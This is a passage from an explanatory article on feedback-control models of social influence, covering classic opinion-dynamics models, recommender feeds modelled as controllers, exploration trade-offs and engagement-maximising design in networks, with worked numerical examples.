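# Feedback-control models of social influence and opinion dynamics

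## What it means to model influence as a feedback loop

Feedback-control models of social influence are mathematical models of how people's opinions change when a person or system observes their responses and uses them to choose what they see or hear next. The models combine control theory with opinion dynamics, a branch of mathematical sociology that describes how people shift their views in response to one another. Control theory is an older branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system by measuring it and acting on the measurements, as a thermostat does with a room. In most recent work the controller is a recommendation algorithm, but the same equations fit a campaigner who polls voters between advertisements or a chatbot whose answers depend on a user's earlier replies. The models represent an opinion as a number, usually between 0 (complete disagreement with a position) and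 1 (complete agreement).

### The parts of the loop

Suppose a news feed shows a reader one political item at a time, records whether she clicks, and uses that record to pick the next item. Real feeds do this at scale. X published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land's trade-press article *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the system scores posts using a user's history and the probabilities of various actions. Control engineers have a name for each part of such a system.

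| Part | In a heated room | In a news feed |
|---|---|---|
| Plant (the system to steer) | The room and the way it gains and loses heat | The readers and their rule for changing opinions |
| Measurement | The thermometer reading | Clicks |
| Controller | The thermostat's switching rule | The ranking algorithm |
| Input | Heat from the radiator | The stance of the item on show |
| Objective | Stay at 20 degrees | As many clicks as possible |

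The reader's opinion is part of the plant, but the feed cannot measure it directly. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) model this with two equations. The first gives the reader's next opinion from her present opinion and the item, and the second gives her click from the same two inputs. They add that engineers do not traditionally design recommenders this way. Engineers usually train a model to predict clicks and then rank items by predicted score, which leaves out the first equation.

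Whether a system is open-loop or closed-loop depends on what information is used to set its input. A control textbook from Pearson defines an open-loop controller as one that computes its action without measuring the output, and a closed-loop controller as one that feeds the measurement back into the computation. An editor who plans the whole week's front pages on Monday is an open-loop controller, however strongly those pages influence readers. If she instead uses Monday's sales to choose Tuesday's page, she is a closed-loop controller.

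A closed loop can push people further in the direction they already lean, or pull them back towards some target. Engineers speak of positive and negative feedback; "reinforcing" and "correcting" are plainer. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate reinforcement with one line of arithmetic. A reader with opinion $x$ sees an item of stance $r$ and moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$x(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,x(t) + \alpha\, r(t).$$

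The feed shows items of stance 1 to anyone above 0.5 and items of stance 0 to everyone else, because people in this example click on what they agree with. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two readers who start at 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.64 and 0.36 after one item, and to about 0.86 and 0.14 after ten. If an open loop instead shows both readers items of stance 0.5, they end at about 0.53 and 0.47 after ten items. The readers are equally impressionable in both runs, and only the rule for choosing items differs.

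De Pasquale and colleagues also consider a feed that occasionally shows a random item. If a fifth of the items are random, the average stance that reaches the upper reader is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so her opinion hovers near 0.9 instead of rising to 1. The random items are an open-loop input that weakens the loop, since their stance doesn't depend on her clicks.

A correcting loop needs a target and a measured shortfall. The same authors describe one that works on exposure, the share of places in the ranking that a group of items receives. Suppose a minority viewpoint is due 30 of the next 100 places. After 50 places, it should have had 15 but has had only 10. The controller raises the score of every item from that viewpoint in proportion to the shortfall, for instance by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. An item with a relevance of 0.55 then ranks above an item from another viewpoint at 0.60. The bonus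 shrinks as the shortfall closes.

The term "correcting" doesn't imply approval, since a propagandist who measures opinion and pushes it back towards the party line whenever it strays also runs a correcting loop. Such loops don't always settle, either. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, warns that feedback can cause instability and carry sensor noise into the system. A controller that removes half of the remaining gap at each step reduces a gap of 0.2 to 0.1 and then 0.05. A controller that applies two and a half times the needed correction turns 0.2 into −0.3 and then 0.45, and the swings keep growing until opinion reaches the end of the scale.

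Whether a loop reinforces or corrects also depends on assumptions about people. De Pasquale and colleagues concede that users sometimes engage with content that offends or enrages them. If the reader in the example does so, the feed shows her stance 0 when she is at 0.6. The averaging rule moves her down to 0.54 and then 0.49, at which point the feed switches sides and sends her back up, so the loop is now correcting rather than reinforcing. Outrage seems unlikely to make people more moderate, so the fault probably lies in the update rule, which draws a reader towards whatever she sees.

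### Three models of people without a controller

To know what a controller adds, we need an account of what people would do without one. Most of the accounts in this literature come from three models. We can show how the models differ with a group of three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, whose opinions start at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0.

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed repeated averaging in 1974 as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates. Each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included:

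$$x(t+1) = W x(t).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the list of everyone's opinions at step $t$, and the entry $w_{ij}$ of the matrix $W$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. Each row of $W$ sums to 1. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) works through a three-person network in which the person in the middle hears everybody and the other two hear only themselves and the middle person. Each person gives equal weight to everyone they hear. If Ben is in the middle and Ana, Ben and Carla start at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, one step gives Ana (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25, Ben (0.1 + 0.4 + 1.0)/3 = 0.5 and Carla (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7. In the long run all three agree on 0.486, which is 2/7 of Ana's starting opinion plus 3/7 of Ben's plus 2/7 of Carla's. Ben's share is larger because of his central position.

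If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, opinions always settle. They settle on a single value if and only if at least one person influences everyone else, directly or through others. The size of the weights affects the final opinions and how quickly the group reaches them, but not whether it agrees. If people give no weight to their own opinions, opinions may never settle. For example, two people who each adopt the other's last opinion will swap views forever.

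Agreement comes too easily in this model. The psychologist Robert Abelson complained in 1964 that a very broad class of models leads to universal consensus, and asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the divided communities that field studies find. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen answered by giving people a memory. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model each person averages what they hear and then mixes in their own initial opinion:

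$$x(t+1) = (I-\Lambda)\,W x(t) + \Lambda\, x(0).$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is person $i$'s stubbornness. At $\lambda_i = 0$ person $i$ follows DeGroot's rule, and at $\lambda_i = 1$ their opinion never changes. Proskurnikov and Tempo instead use $\Lambda$ for susceptibility, which is one minus stubbornness. If all three people have a stubbornness of 0.5, Ana hears an average of 0.25, as before, and moves to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.175. Ben moves to 0.45 and Carla to 0.85.

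To find where this ends, set $x(t+1)$ and $x(t)$ equal to the same list $x^*$ and solve:

$$x^* = \big(I - (I-\Lambda)W\big)^{-1}\Lambda\, x(0).$$

For the three people, the steady state is about 0.215, 0.446 and 0.815, so their opinions have moved closer but still differ. *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology* (Friedkin, 2015) shows that consensus is impossible if any two stubborn people start with different opinions. If everyone agreed on a value $c$, each stubborn person would mix $c$ with their initial opinion, and the result could equal $c$ only if that initial opinion was also $c$.

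Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) state in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* that $x^*$ is the only steady state, and that opinions converge to it from any starting point, if and only if every person is either stubborn to some degree or influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is. In the example, opinions converge because their distances from $x^*$ evolve by $(I-\Lambda)W$ alone, whose rows sum to 0.5. The largest distance therefore at least halves at every step, and falls from 0.185 to 0.040 in the first. A subgroup with no stubborn members that listens to nobody stubborn follows DeGroot's rule, and may agree or oscillate.

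The two models differ in stability, meaning whether disturbances die away. Suppose a single persuasive message raises Ben's opinion by 0.07. Under DeGroot's rule, the eventual consensus permanently rises by 3/7 of that, or 0.03. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the effect vanishes because $x^*$ depends on the initial opinions, the weights and the stubbornness, none of which the message changes. A modeller who chooses between these rules therefore decides in advance whether a short campaign can have a lasting effect.

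Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, derived the initial opinion from outside conditions, such as the characteristics of the person and the group, which keep acting on all the later opinions. On that reading, stubbornness reflects the continuing effect of circumstances as much as obstinacy. Their basic model used one weight for the whole group, while later versions give each person their own.

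The third model drops the fixed network. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, studied people who listen only to opinions near their own. If $N_i(t)$ is the set of people whose opinions lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of person $i$'s, including $i$, then

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t),$$

which is the plain average over that set. With $\varepsilon = 0.35$, Ana and Ben hear each other and meet at 0.25, while Carla hears nobody and stays at 1.0. Nothing changes after that. With $\varepsilon = 0.65$ the first step gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7, exactly as under DeGroot's rule, because Ben again hears both the others and they do not hear each other. But now all three are within range, and at the second step they agree on 0.483.

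Ana and Carla start 0.9 apart in that second run but still end up agreeing, because Ben's opinion lies between theirs and draws both inwards. But if two adjacent opinions are ever more than $\varepsilon$ apart, the gap between them never closes, because nobody on one side hears anybody on the other. Hegselmann and Krause ran the model with 625 people at random starting opinions. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 38 distinct opinions survived, at 0.15 the group ended in two camps, and at 0.25 everyone agreed. Those were single runs, but 50 repetitions at each of 40 values of $\varepsilon$ gave the same general progression. The camps form because people at the extremes have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch up. The bunches then attract people from the thinly populated middle until a gap wider than $\varepsilon$ opens there.

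So Abelson's question has at least two answers. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, disagreement lasts because people stay attached to their initial opinions. In bounded-confidence models such as Hegselmann-Krause, it lasts because people ignore opinions too far from their own. A modeller cannot tell from a snapshot of a divided population which mechanism is at work. But a controller would have to treat the two populations differently, because a Friedkin-Johnsen person moves a little toward any opinion they hear, however distant, while a Hegselmann-Krause person does not respond to opinions more than $\varepsilon$ from their own.

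### From averaging to control

The idea of treating society as a control problem is older than most of these models. In the middle of the last century, Norbert Wiener hoped that cybernetics, his general science of control and communication, would become a tool for studying social processes. The psychologist John French proposed the first averaging model in 1956, and Abelson, DeGroot, Friedkin and Johnsen, and Krause built on it over the next four decades. Yet in 2017 Proskurnikov and Tempo wrote that the social realm "has remained almost untouched by modern control theory". Research on recommenders developed separately, and *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes the effort to unite the two fields as limited but growing fast. Rossi and colleagues modeled the feedback loop between a recommender and a single user in work published in its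 final form in 2022, which the next section discusses. Sprenger and colleagues extended the loop to a network in 2024. In 2026 Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed a network-aware recommender that works from online data, and Mariano and Frasca's *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) moved to continuous time and several topics at once. A follow-up from September, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), addresses the problem of finding the best controller rule within a restricted form.

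### The recommender as one more person

The step from an opinion model to a control model is short. Sprenger and colleagues begin with a Friedkin-Johnsen network of $n+1$ people and declare that the last one is the recommender. Its "opinion" is the stance of the item it shows. Since the platform picks that stance, no averaging rule governs it, and the last row of the equations can go. The last column has to stay, because it holds the weights that the $n$ real people give to the recommender. Call that column $w$, and from here on let $W$ and $\Lambda$ refer to the real people only. Then

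$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + \Lambda\, x(0), \qquad A = (I-\Lambda)W, \quad B = (I-\Lambda)w,$$

where $u(t)$ is the stance on show at step $t$. This is the standard form of a linear control system with a constant term added, which means that decades of engineering results apply to it. Each new opinion is still a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so no choice of items can push anybody off the scale.

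Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give the feed a fifth of their attention and shrink their other weights to match. With stubbornness still at 0.5, their opinions after the first step are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.78, plus 0.1 times the item's stance, so an item of stance 1 puts them at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.88. If the feed always shows stance 0, they settle at about 0.154, 0.365 and 0.716, and if it always shows stance 1, at about 0.320, 0.531 and 0.883. An item of stance 1 directly adds only 0.1 per step, but the long-run difference is 0.167 for everyone because people carry part of each shift into the next step and pass part of it to others.

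If the values of $u(t)$ are chosen in advance, the equation describes an open loop. Proskurnikov and Tempo review an older model of this kind, due to Taylor, in which media sources with constant opinions act on a group. They note that such sources can be treated as extra, perfectly stubborn members. A source becomes a controller when a rule computes $u(t)$ from how $x(t)$ responds.

The same device works with bounded confidence, and it shows how much an input's effect depends on the plant. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon = 0.35$, Ana and Ben are stuck at 0.25 and Carla at 1.0, and without an input the split is permanent. An item that expresses Ana and Ben's own view, 0.25, has no effect on Carla, who is out of range. An item at 0.7 reaches only Carla and moves her to 0.85. An item at 0.52 then reaches all three, moving Ana and Ben to 0.34 and Carla to 0.685. They are now within range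 of each other, and at the next step they agree on 0.455 without another item.

Treating a recommender as a person is convenient but requires strong assumptions. Every item must have a position on the same scale as people's opinions, and the algorithm's selection must influence people as a friend's view does, with a weight that never changes. Some evidence supports a weight above zero. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* cites a 2013 finding by Adomavicius and colleagues that the ratings a recommender displays can shift the ratings consumers give. But a shift in product ratings does not provide an estimate of $B$ for political views. Sprenger and colleagues' version also sends the same item to everyone at each step. This suits their example of a television channel, whose broadcasts also reach non-viewers through conversation. For social media, they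 argue that platforms group people into pools that share recommendations. Mariano and Frasca instead allow a separate input for every person and topic.

### What a modeller has to decide

Anyone who builds such a model has five choices to make, and the order matters because each one narrows those that follow.

1. How people update. Besides the choice among the three rules above, the modeller must say how many topics there are and whether they interact. Mariano and Frasca include a matrix that lets a person's opinion on one topic pull on their opinion on another, and they have to restrict its entries to keep the group stable even before any recommender appears.

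2. What the controller observes. Sprenger and colleagues assume that it measures everyone's opinion exactly, on the ground that clicks and comments allow an estimate. Clicks are a poor thermometer, though. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a missing click may mean that the person never saw the item. People can also vanish from the data. In one of their simulations a platform starts with 495 users from one group and 505 from another, and at each round recommends something to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Users who get nothing leave, and newcomers resemble whoever is already there. The second group gradually takes over, and a controller that measures only active users would read this as a change of opinion.

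3. What it optimises, and over what period. The objective may be engagement alone, or engagement with a penalty for polarisation, or engagement subject to a minimum of exposure for each viewpoint. The period can matter as much as the quantity. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 210 users, ten of whom favour a niche creator. Giving everyone their favourite is the best policy today, but it leaves that creator with less than 5% of the exposure, too little to stay. Once the creator has gone, the relevance of the best remaining item for those ten users drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

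4. What the controller knows about the plant. Model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model and then replans after each step, needs $A$, $B$ and $\Lambda$. Sprenger and colleagues say outright that no real platform has them, and use the method as a benchmark for a simpler controller that sees only current opinions. A third possibility is to learn what is needed from clicks while the system runs.

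5. Whether people adapt. In all three opinion models the weights, the stubbornness and the range of confidence belong to the person, and stay the same whatever the recommender does. Nobody learns to discount a feed that keeps pushing, and nobody voices an opinion for the sake of its effect on others, as the strategic agents of a later section do. If people do respond to the attempt to influence them, the plant changes whenever the controller does, and weights estimated under last year's feed may be wrong for the one that replaces it.

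## Modelling one user and one recommender

The smallest closed loop has one reader, one feed and one issue. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019) analysed this loop in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, and several later models build on theirs. Their reader visits a news aggregator that offers articles for or against a proposal. Her initial opinion always influences her, unlike the readers in the example from De Pasquale and colleagues, whom the feed can push all the way to 0 or 1.

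### The reader and the feed

Opinions here run from −1 (fully against the proposal) to 1 (fully for it), and every article has a stance $p$ of either −1 or +1. At each step the reader's opinion $o$ changes to

$$o(t+1) = \alpha\, o(0) + \beta\, o(t) + \gamma\, p(t),$$

where the three weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This is a Friedkin-Johnsen person who hears only herself and the feed. Her stubbornness is $\alpha$, the weight on her present opinion is $\beta$, and the weight on the article is $\gamma$. She updates on every article the feed shows her, whether or not she opens it, because Rossi and colleagues assume that the headline is enough to influence her.

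She clicks with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, o\,p.$$

A reader with an opinion of 0.3 therefore clicks on 65% of supportive articles and 35% of opposing ones. Rossi and colleagues adapted this click rule from Dandekar, Goel and Lee's 2013 definition of a biased user.

The feed counts how often it has shown each stance and how often the reader clicked on it. It first shows one article of each stance, in random order. After that, it shows the stance with the higher ratio of clicks to showings with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other with probability $\varepsilon$. If the ratios are equal, it chooses between them with equal probability. Most of the simulations use $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Occasionally showing the less successful stance is called exploration, and it allows the feed to correct a wrong ranking of the two stances.

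For a reader with opinion $o$, the probability of clicking on a supportive article minus the probability of clicking on an opposing one is exactly $o$. By comparing click ratios, the feed in effect estimates the sign of $o$.

### Two long-run opinions

Suppose the supportive stance stays ahead in the count. The average article then has stance $(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1-2\varepsilon$. Once the reader's average opinion $m$ has stopped changing, it must satisfy $m = \alpha\, o(0) + \beta m + \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)$. Since $1-\beta = \alpha+\gamma$, this gives the upper of two long-run opinions, and the same steps with the opposing stance ahead give the lower one:

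$$m_{\pm} = \frac{\alpha\, o(0) \pm \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

The click rate in the supportive case is the average of the two click probabilities, weighted by how often each stance appears, which gives $(1-\varepsilon)(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 m_+) + \varepsilon(\tfrac12-\tfrac12 m_+) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)m_+$. In the opposing case the rate is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)m_-$.

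Each outcome has to sustain itself. The supportive stance can stay ahead only if the reader ends up on its side of zero, so $m_+$ must be positive, and by the same argument the opposing stance needs a negative $m_-$. Both are possible when

$$|o(0)| < \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}(1-2\varepsilon).$$

A reader whose initial opinion is stronger than this always ends up with a feed that agrees with her. If her initial opinion is weaker, the feed may end up either agreeing or disagreeing with her.

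With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.15$, $\beta = 0.70$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an initial opinion of 0.30, the long-run opinion is $(0.045 \pm 0.135)/0.30$, which is 0.60 or −0.30. The corresponding click rates are 0.77 and 0.635. The initial opinion is well below the threshold of 0.9, so either outcome can occur. If the feed instead picks articles by coin toss, the reader's opinion settles around 0.15. She then clicks half the time whatever her opinion, because it raises her click probability on one stance by as much as it lowers it on the other.

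In the first simulation of this case that Rossi and colleagues describe, the user's opinion is often around 0.65, the level it reaches after an unbroken run of supportive articles. A single opposing article lowers it from 0.65 to 0.35, and each supportive article after that closes 30% of the remaining gap to 0.65. These dips bring the average down to 0.60.

They also ran the model 1,000 times for each of 21 initial opinions from −1 to 1, and the average opinions clustered in two bands around the formula's two lines. To check the threshold, they used a more stubborn reader, with $\alpha = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 0.10$, which lowers the threshold to 0.45. Both outcomes appeared when the initial opinion was within 0.45 of zero, and only the outcome matching the initial opinion appeared beyond that. These checks matter because the derivation assumes that the same stance leads throughout, which isn't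 strictly true. In one run, the opposing stance dominated the early steps before the supportive one took over permanently.

### How a reader ends up on the wrong side

A reader who starts at 0.30 can finish at −0.30 through bad luck in the first few steps. With the numbers above, she has about a one-in-eight chance of clicking on the first opposing article and ignoring the first supportive one. The opposing stance then leads by one click to none, and the feed shows it 95% of the time. Two more opposing articles in a row would take her opinion below zero, and the feed's initially wrong ranking would then be correct.

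This is also a poor result for the platform, which collects 0.635 clicks per article when it could have had 0.77. Exploration doesn't correct the mistake, because a reader at −0.30 clicks on a supportive article 35% of the time and an opposing one 65% of the time, so exploration favours the opposing articles the feed already shows. To find the better outcome, the feed would have to show supportive articles for many steps in a row and get fewer clicks until her opinion shifted. It can't plan this because it only counts clicks and has no model of how her opinion changes.

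Rossi and colleagues conclude that personalised recommendations typically make opinions more extreme, meaning further from zero than the initial opinion. The move from 0.30 to 0.60 fits this definition, but the move from 0.30 to −0.30 doesn't, though most people would think it more serious. A reader who starts above 0.9 becomes less extreme, because the articles she receives average only 0.9.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. The authors measure "opinion distortion" against the random feed, which gives 0.45 in either direction. But the random feed itself halves this reader's opinion, from 0.30 to 0.15. Compared with no feed, which would leave her at 0.30, the personalised feed moves her up by 0.30 or down by 0.60.

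### Exploration as a remedy

The model has one setting that a platform could adjust, the exploration rate $\varepsilon$. For the same reader, the formulas give the following.

| $\varepsilon$ | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 or −0.30 | 0.77 or 0.635 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 or −0.20 | 0.675 or 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 or −0.10 | 0.60 or 0.525 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.545 |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

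More exploration brings the two outcomes closer together and reduces clicks. When exploration reaches 0.35, the lower outcome disappears and the articles average 0.30, so the feed leaves this reader where she started. A platform could not find that setting without knowing her initial opinion.

The two effects don't shrink at the same rate. The distortion $\Delta = \pm\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}(1-2\varepsilon)$ falls in a straight line as $\varepsilon$ rises, whereas the gain in clicks over a random feed contains the square of $1-2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ goes from 0.05 to 0.15, the distortion drops by 22%, and the click gain in the better outcome drops by 35%, from 0.27 to 0.175. So the first doses of randomness cost the platform proportionally more than they spare the reader. Rossi and colleagues eliminate $\varepsilon$ from the two expressions to get

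$$\text{click gain} = \frac{\alpha}{2\gamma}\,o(0)\,\Delta + \frac{\alpha+\gamma}{2\gamma}\,\Delta^2.$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side except $\Delta$ describes the reader. A platform that adjusts $\varepsilon$ therefore moves along a fixed curve and cannot get more clicks at the same level of distortion. Simulations at 17 values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.5 stayed close to this curve.

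De Pasquale and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a population without stubbornness. They simulated 100 users over 30 steps, using their feed with occasional random items. Half the users started with opinions between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other half between 0.5 and 0.7. Over 200 trials, a larger share $\varepsilon$ of random items reduced both polarisation and engagement. Their $\varepsilon$ counts all random items, so their 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 in the table. This feed has direct access to users' opinions, so nobody ends up on the wrong side by accident.

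The engagement half of that result is weaker than the polarisation half. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest modelling engagement as proportional to opinion times stance. That product measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, but their scale runs from 0 to 1, so the product is zero when a user at 0 sees an item of stance 0, even though the two agree perfectly. A feed that maximised it would show stance 1 to everybody. They regard random items as a crude remedy and prefer a ranking required to give each viewpoint a minimum amount of exposure. Within that constraint, the feed can pick items that suit the user in other respects, and so lose fewer clicks.

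In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled a reader whose interest in each item can be any number, positive or negative. In their simulations, a click usually raises her interest in the item and a missing click lowers it. They call the loop degenerate if her interests drift arbitrarily far from where they began. They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens with any item the feed keeps showing forever. Roughly, it is enough that interest above some level always has a chance of rising further and interest below it always has a chance of falling further. The feed then controls only how fast her interest drifts.

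Jiang and colleagues simulated feeds that showed a reader five of 100 items at a time. A purely random feed degenerated most slowly. A feed with exact data on the reader's interests, which showed her current favourites, degenerated faster than feeds run by two standard learning algorithms. Adding a little noise to this feed made it degenerate faster still, because the random draws turned up items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of her original favourites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process.

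Exploration thus both dilutes the feed's influence and reveals which items work best. The Rossi model has only two stances to try, so there is little to learn and dilution dominates. In a large catalogue, the effect of learning can outweigh dilution. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining continual exploration with a pool of items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the feed need not repeat any item indefinitely. Even a growing pool failed for feeds that always showed the current favourites.

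The reader's stubbornness keeps the Rossi model from degenerating. Without it ($\alpha = 0$), her long-run opinion becomes either $1-2\varepsilon$ or $-(1-2\varepsilon)$, and both are possible whatever her initial opinion.

### Two stances and a click rule

The polarising result depends heavily on the supply of articles. If a reader with an opinion of 0.30 received only articles of stance 0.30, her next opinion would be a weighted average of three numbers that all equal 0.30, so her opinion would never change. Personalisation changes her opinion in this model because the article closest to her view has a stance of 1.

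The supply also explains why extreme readers click more. When the feed shows the better stance, the click probability is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|o|$, so a reader at 0 clicks half the time and a reader at 1 always clicks. This looks like an assumption that strong views make people keener. But for articles at −1 and +1,

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,o\,p = 1-\tfrac12|o-p|,$$

and the right-hand side simply rewards closeness between reader and article. Extreme readers click most because they are the only ones who can find an article that matches their view.

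The two formulas give different click probabilities for articles whose stances lie between the two extremes. Under the closeness formula, a reader at 0.30 is certain to click on an article at 0.30 and clicks on one at 1 with probability 0.65. Under the product formula, the probabilities are 0.545 and 0.65, so a feed designed to maximize clicks would still choose the extreme article. Anyone who extends the model to a full range of stances has to choose between these formulas, and click data from a feed with only two stances cannot help them decide.

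In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) base the reward on how close an item's stance is to the reader's opinion. They keep the Rossi update rule but let items take any stance. Their feed repeats the item with the highest reward so far and tries a random new one at fixed intervals. They solve exactly the case where the feed tries a single random item at the start and then repeats it forever. If readers have no stubbornness, each ends up at the stance of her own item. If those stances also come from the same distribution as the initial opinions, the final distribution of opinions matches the initial one, so a survey that compared only the two distributions would find no effect, although nearly everyone's opinion has changed. The average squared change is twice the variance of opinions.

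That exact case is an open loop, since the reader's responses never change what she sees. But when Lanzetti and colleagues simulated feeds that keep exploring, they again found that, for readers with little stubbornness, the settings that moved individuals most changed the overall distribution least. The pattern also depends on which items are available. In another simulation, 5,000 users started with opinions evenly spread between 0 and 2 while the random items centred on 0, and the population drifted towards the items.

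Rossi and colleagues also assume that a headline alone influences the reader, and they call this assumption conservative. Because every article influences her equally, whether or not she opens it, her confirmation bias affects only her clicks, and any bias in her opinion must come from the recommender. They argue that if she learned only from articles she opened, she would also be filtering the news herself, and the bias could only be stronger.

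Whether that follows depends on what happens to her opinion when she doesn't click. If it stays the same, she settles in the numerical case at about 0.64 or −0.32, slightly further out than 0.60 or −0.30, as they predict. If her initial opinion instead influences her at every step, while articles influence her only when she opens them, she settles at about 0.59 or −0.14. In that version the headline assumption overstates the feed's effect, particularly when she settles on the negative side. The assumption is useful for isolating the recommender's contribution, but it isn't always the cautious choice.

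### Many users, more stances and viral content

In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Ella Davidson and Mengbin Ye simulate 500 users who scroll through short videos. The number of available stances, which lie between −1 and 1, ranges from two to 101. The users influence one another only through the feed, which depends partly on what is popular.

Each user can like a video, dislike it or do neither, and is almost certain to like one that matches her opinion. She also watches a fraction $w$ of it, given by

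$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5xs}},$$

where $x$ is her opinion and $s$ the video's stance. Likes therefore follow a closeness rule and watching follows a product rule. A user at 0.3 watches 61% of a video that matches her view and 82% of one at stance 1. Everyone watches half of a neutral video, even people who are neutral themselves, which the authors acknowledge as a limitation. The more she watches, the more the video moves her:

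$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,\big[w s + (1-w)\,x(t)\big] + 0.1\,x(0).$$

The feed gives each stance a score for each user. In most runs, half of the score reflects the user's own past likes and watching, and the other half, the virality term, is the stance's share of everybody's recent likes. A softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities by making each stance's probability proportional to $e^{aP}$, where $P$ is its score and $a$ sets how strongly the feed favours high scores. With $a = 7$, the feed picks a stance that scores 0.8 about 16 times as often as one that scores 0.4, and with $a = 2$, about twice as often. Under the $\varepsilon$ rule, by contrast, the less successful stance keeps a fixed share of articles however badly it does.

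Davidson and Ye ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, using both a mostly neutral population and a divided one. They measured polarisation as dispersion, which is twice the average distance from the mean opinion. With only two stances, at −1 and 1, users watched and liked more than 90% of what they saw, and both populations split towards the extremes. When they added a neutral stance, the neutral videos went viral and dispersion fell sharply. With 11 or more stances, most users could find something near their own view, and opinions changed little. This fits the single-reader calculation, in which an article that matches the reader's opinion leaves it unchanged.

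With 11 stances available, the feed made the mostly neutral population more dispersed when the weight on virality was below one half. Above one half, a single stance tended to dominate, and dispersion fell. In a run with 21 stances, the one at 0.1 became popular after about 800 steps and drew most opinions to between 0 and 0.2.

Both starting populations are centred on zero, so a stance near zero is the one that the widest range of users can like. This result is therefore not evidence that viral content has a moderating effect. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users' Opinion*, a short conference paper on the same model, Davidson and Ye say they would expect a radicalised population if extreme content went viral, though this never happened in their simulations.

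The results also depend on how impressionable the users are. Davidson and Ye gave the initial opinion a weight of 0.1 in the main simulations and repeated them with a weight of 0.8. With 21 stances and a weight of 0.1, a feed that strongly favoured high scores raised the dispersion of the mostly neutral population by about a third, whereas with a weight of 0.8, dispersion fell at every setting of $a$. The same feed can therefore polarise one population and moderate another that differs only in stubbornness, an exception to their report that the results do not differ substantially between the two weights. They chose both weights rather than estimating them from data.

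## Designing a recommender that maximises engagement in a network

Davidson and Ye's users influence one another only through the feed, but real users also talk to each other. If someone mostly hears like-minded friends, as De Pasquale and colleagues point out, giving her a more varied feed may do little to the opinions of the group. Sprenger and colleagues work out which items a recommender should show to get the most engagement in the Friedkin-Johnsen network from the first section. The recommender sees everyone's opinion and shows them all the same item. Opinions and stances again run from 0 to 1, and the equation is

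$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + \Lambda\,x(0).$$

### How far any feed can move people

Suppose the feed always shows stance $u$. Setting $x(t+1)$ and $x(t)$ equal gives the steady state

$$x^* = l + C\,u, \qquad l = (I-A)^{-1}\Lambda\,x(0), \qquad C = (I-A)^{-1}B.$$

The list $l$ holds the opinions at which people settle if the feed always shows stance 0, and $l + C$ holds those for stance 1. These are Sprenger and colleagues' reachability bounds. Long-run opinions stay within these bounds even if the feed varies its items, because the model has no negative weights, so raising an item's stance never lowers anybody's opinion.

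The entry $C_i$ is person $i$'s responsiveness, which is the weight of the item's stance in their long-run opinion. That opinion is a weighted average of the item's stance and the initial opinions of stubborn people. For Ana, Ben and Carla, who each have a stubbornness of 0.5 and give the feed a fifth of their attention, $C_i$ is one sixth. A person who has no stubbornness and hears nobody stubborn, even indirectly, has a responsiveness of 1, so given enough time the feed could move her opinion anywhere on the scale.

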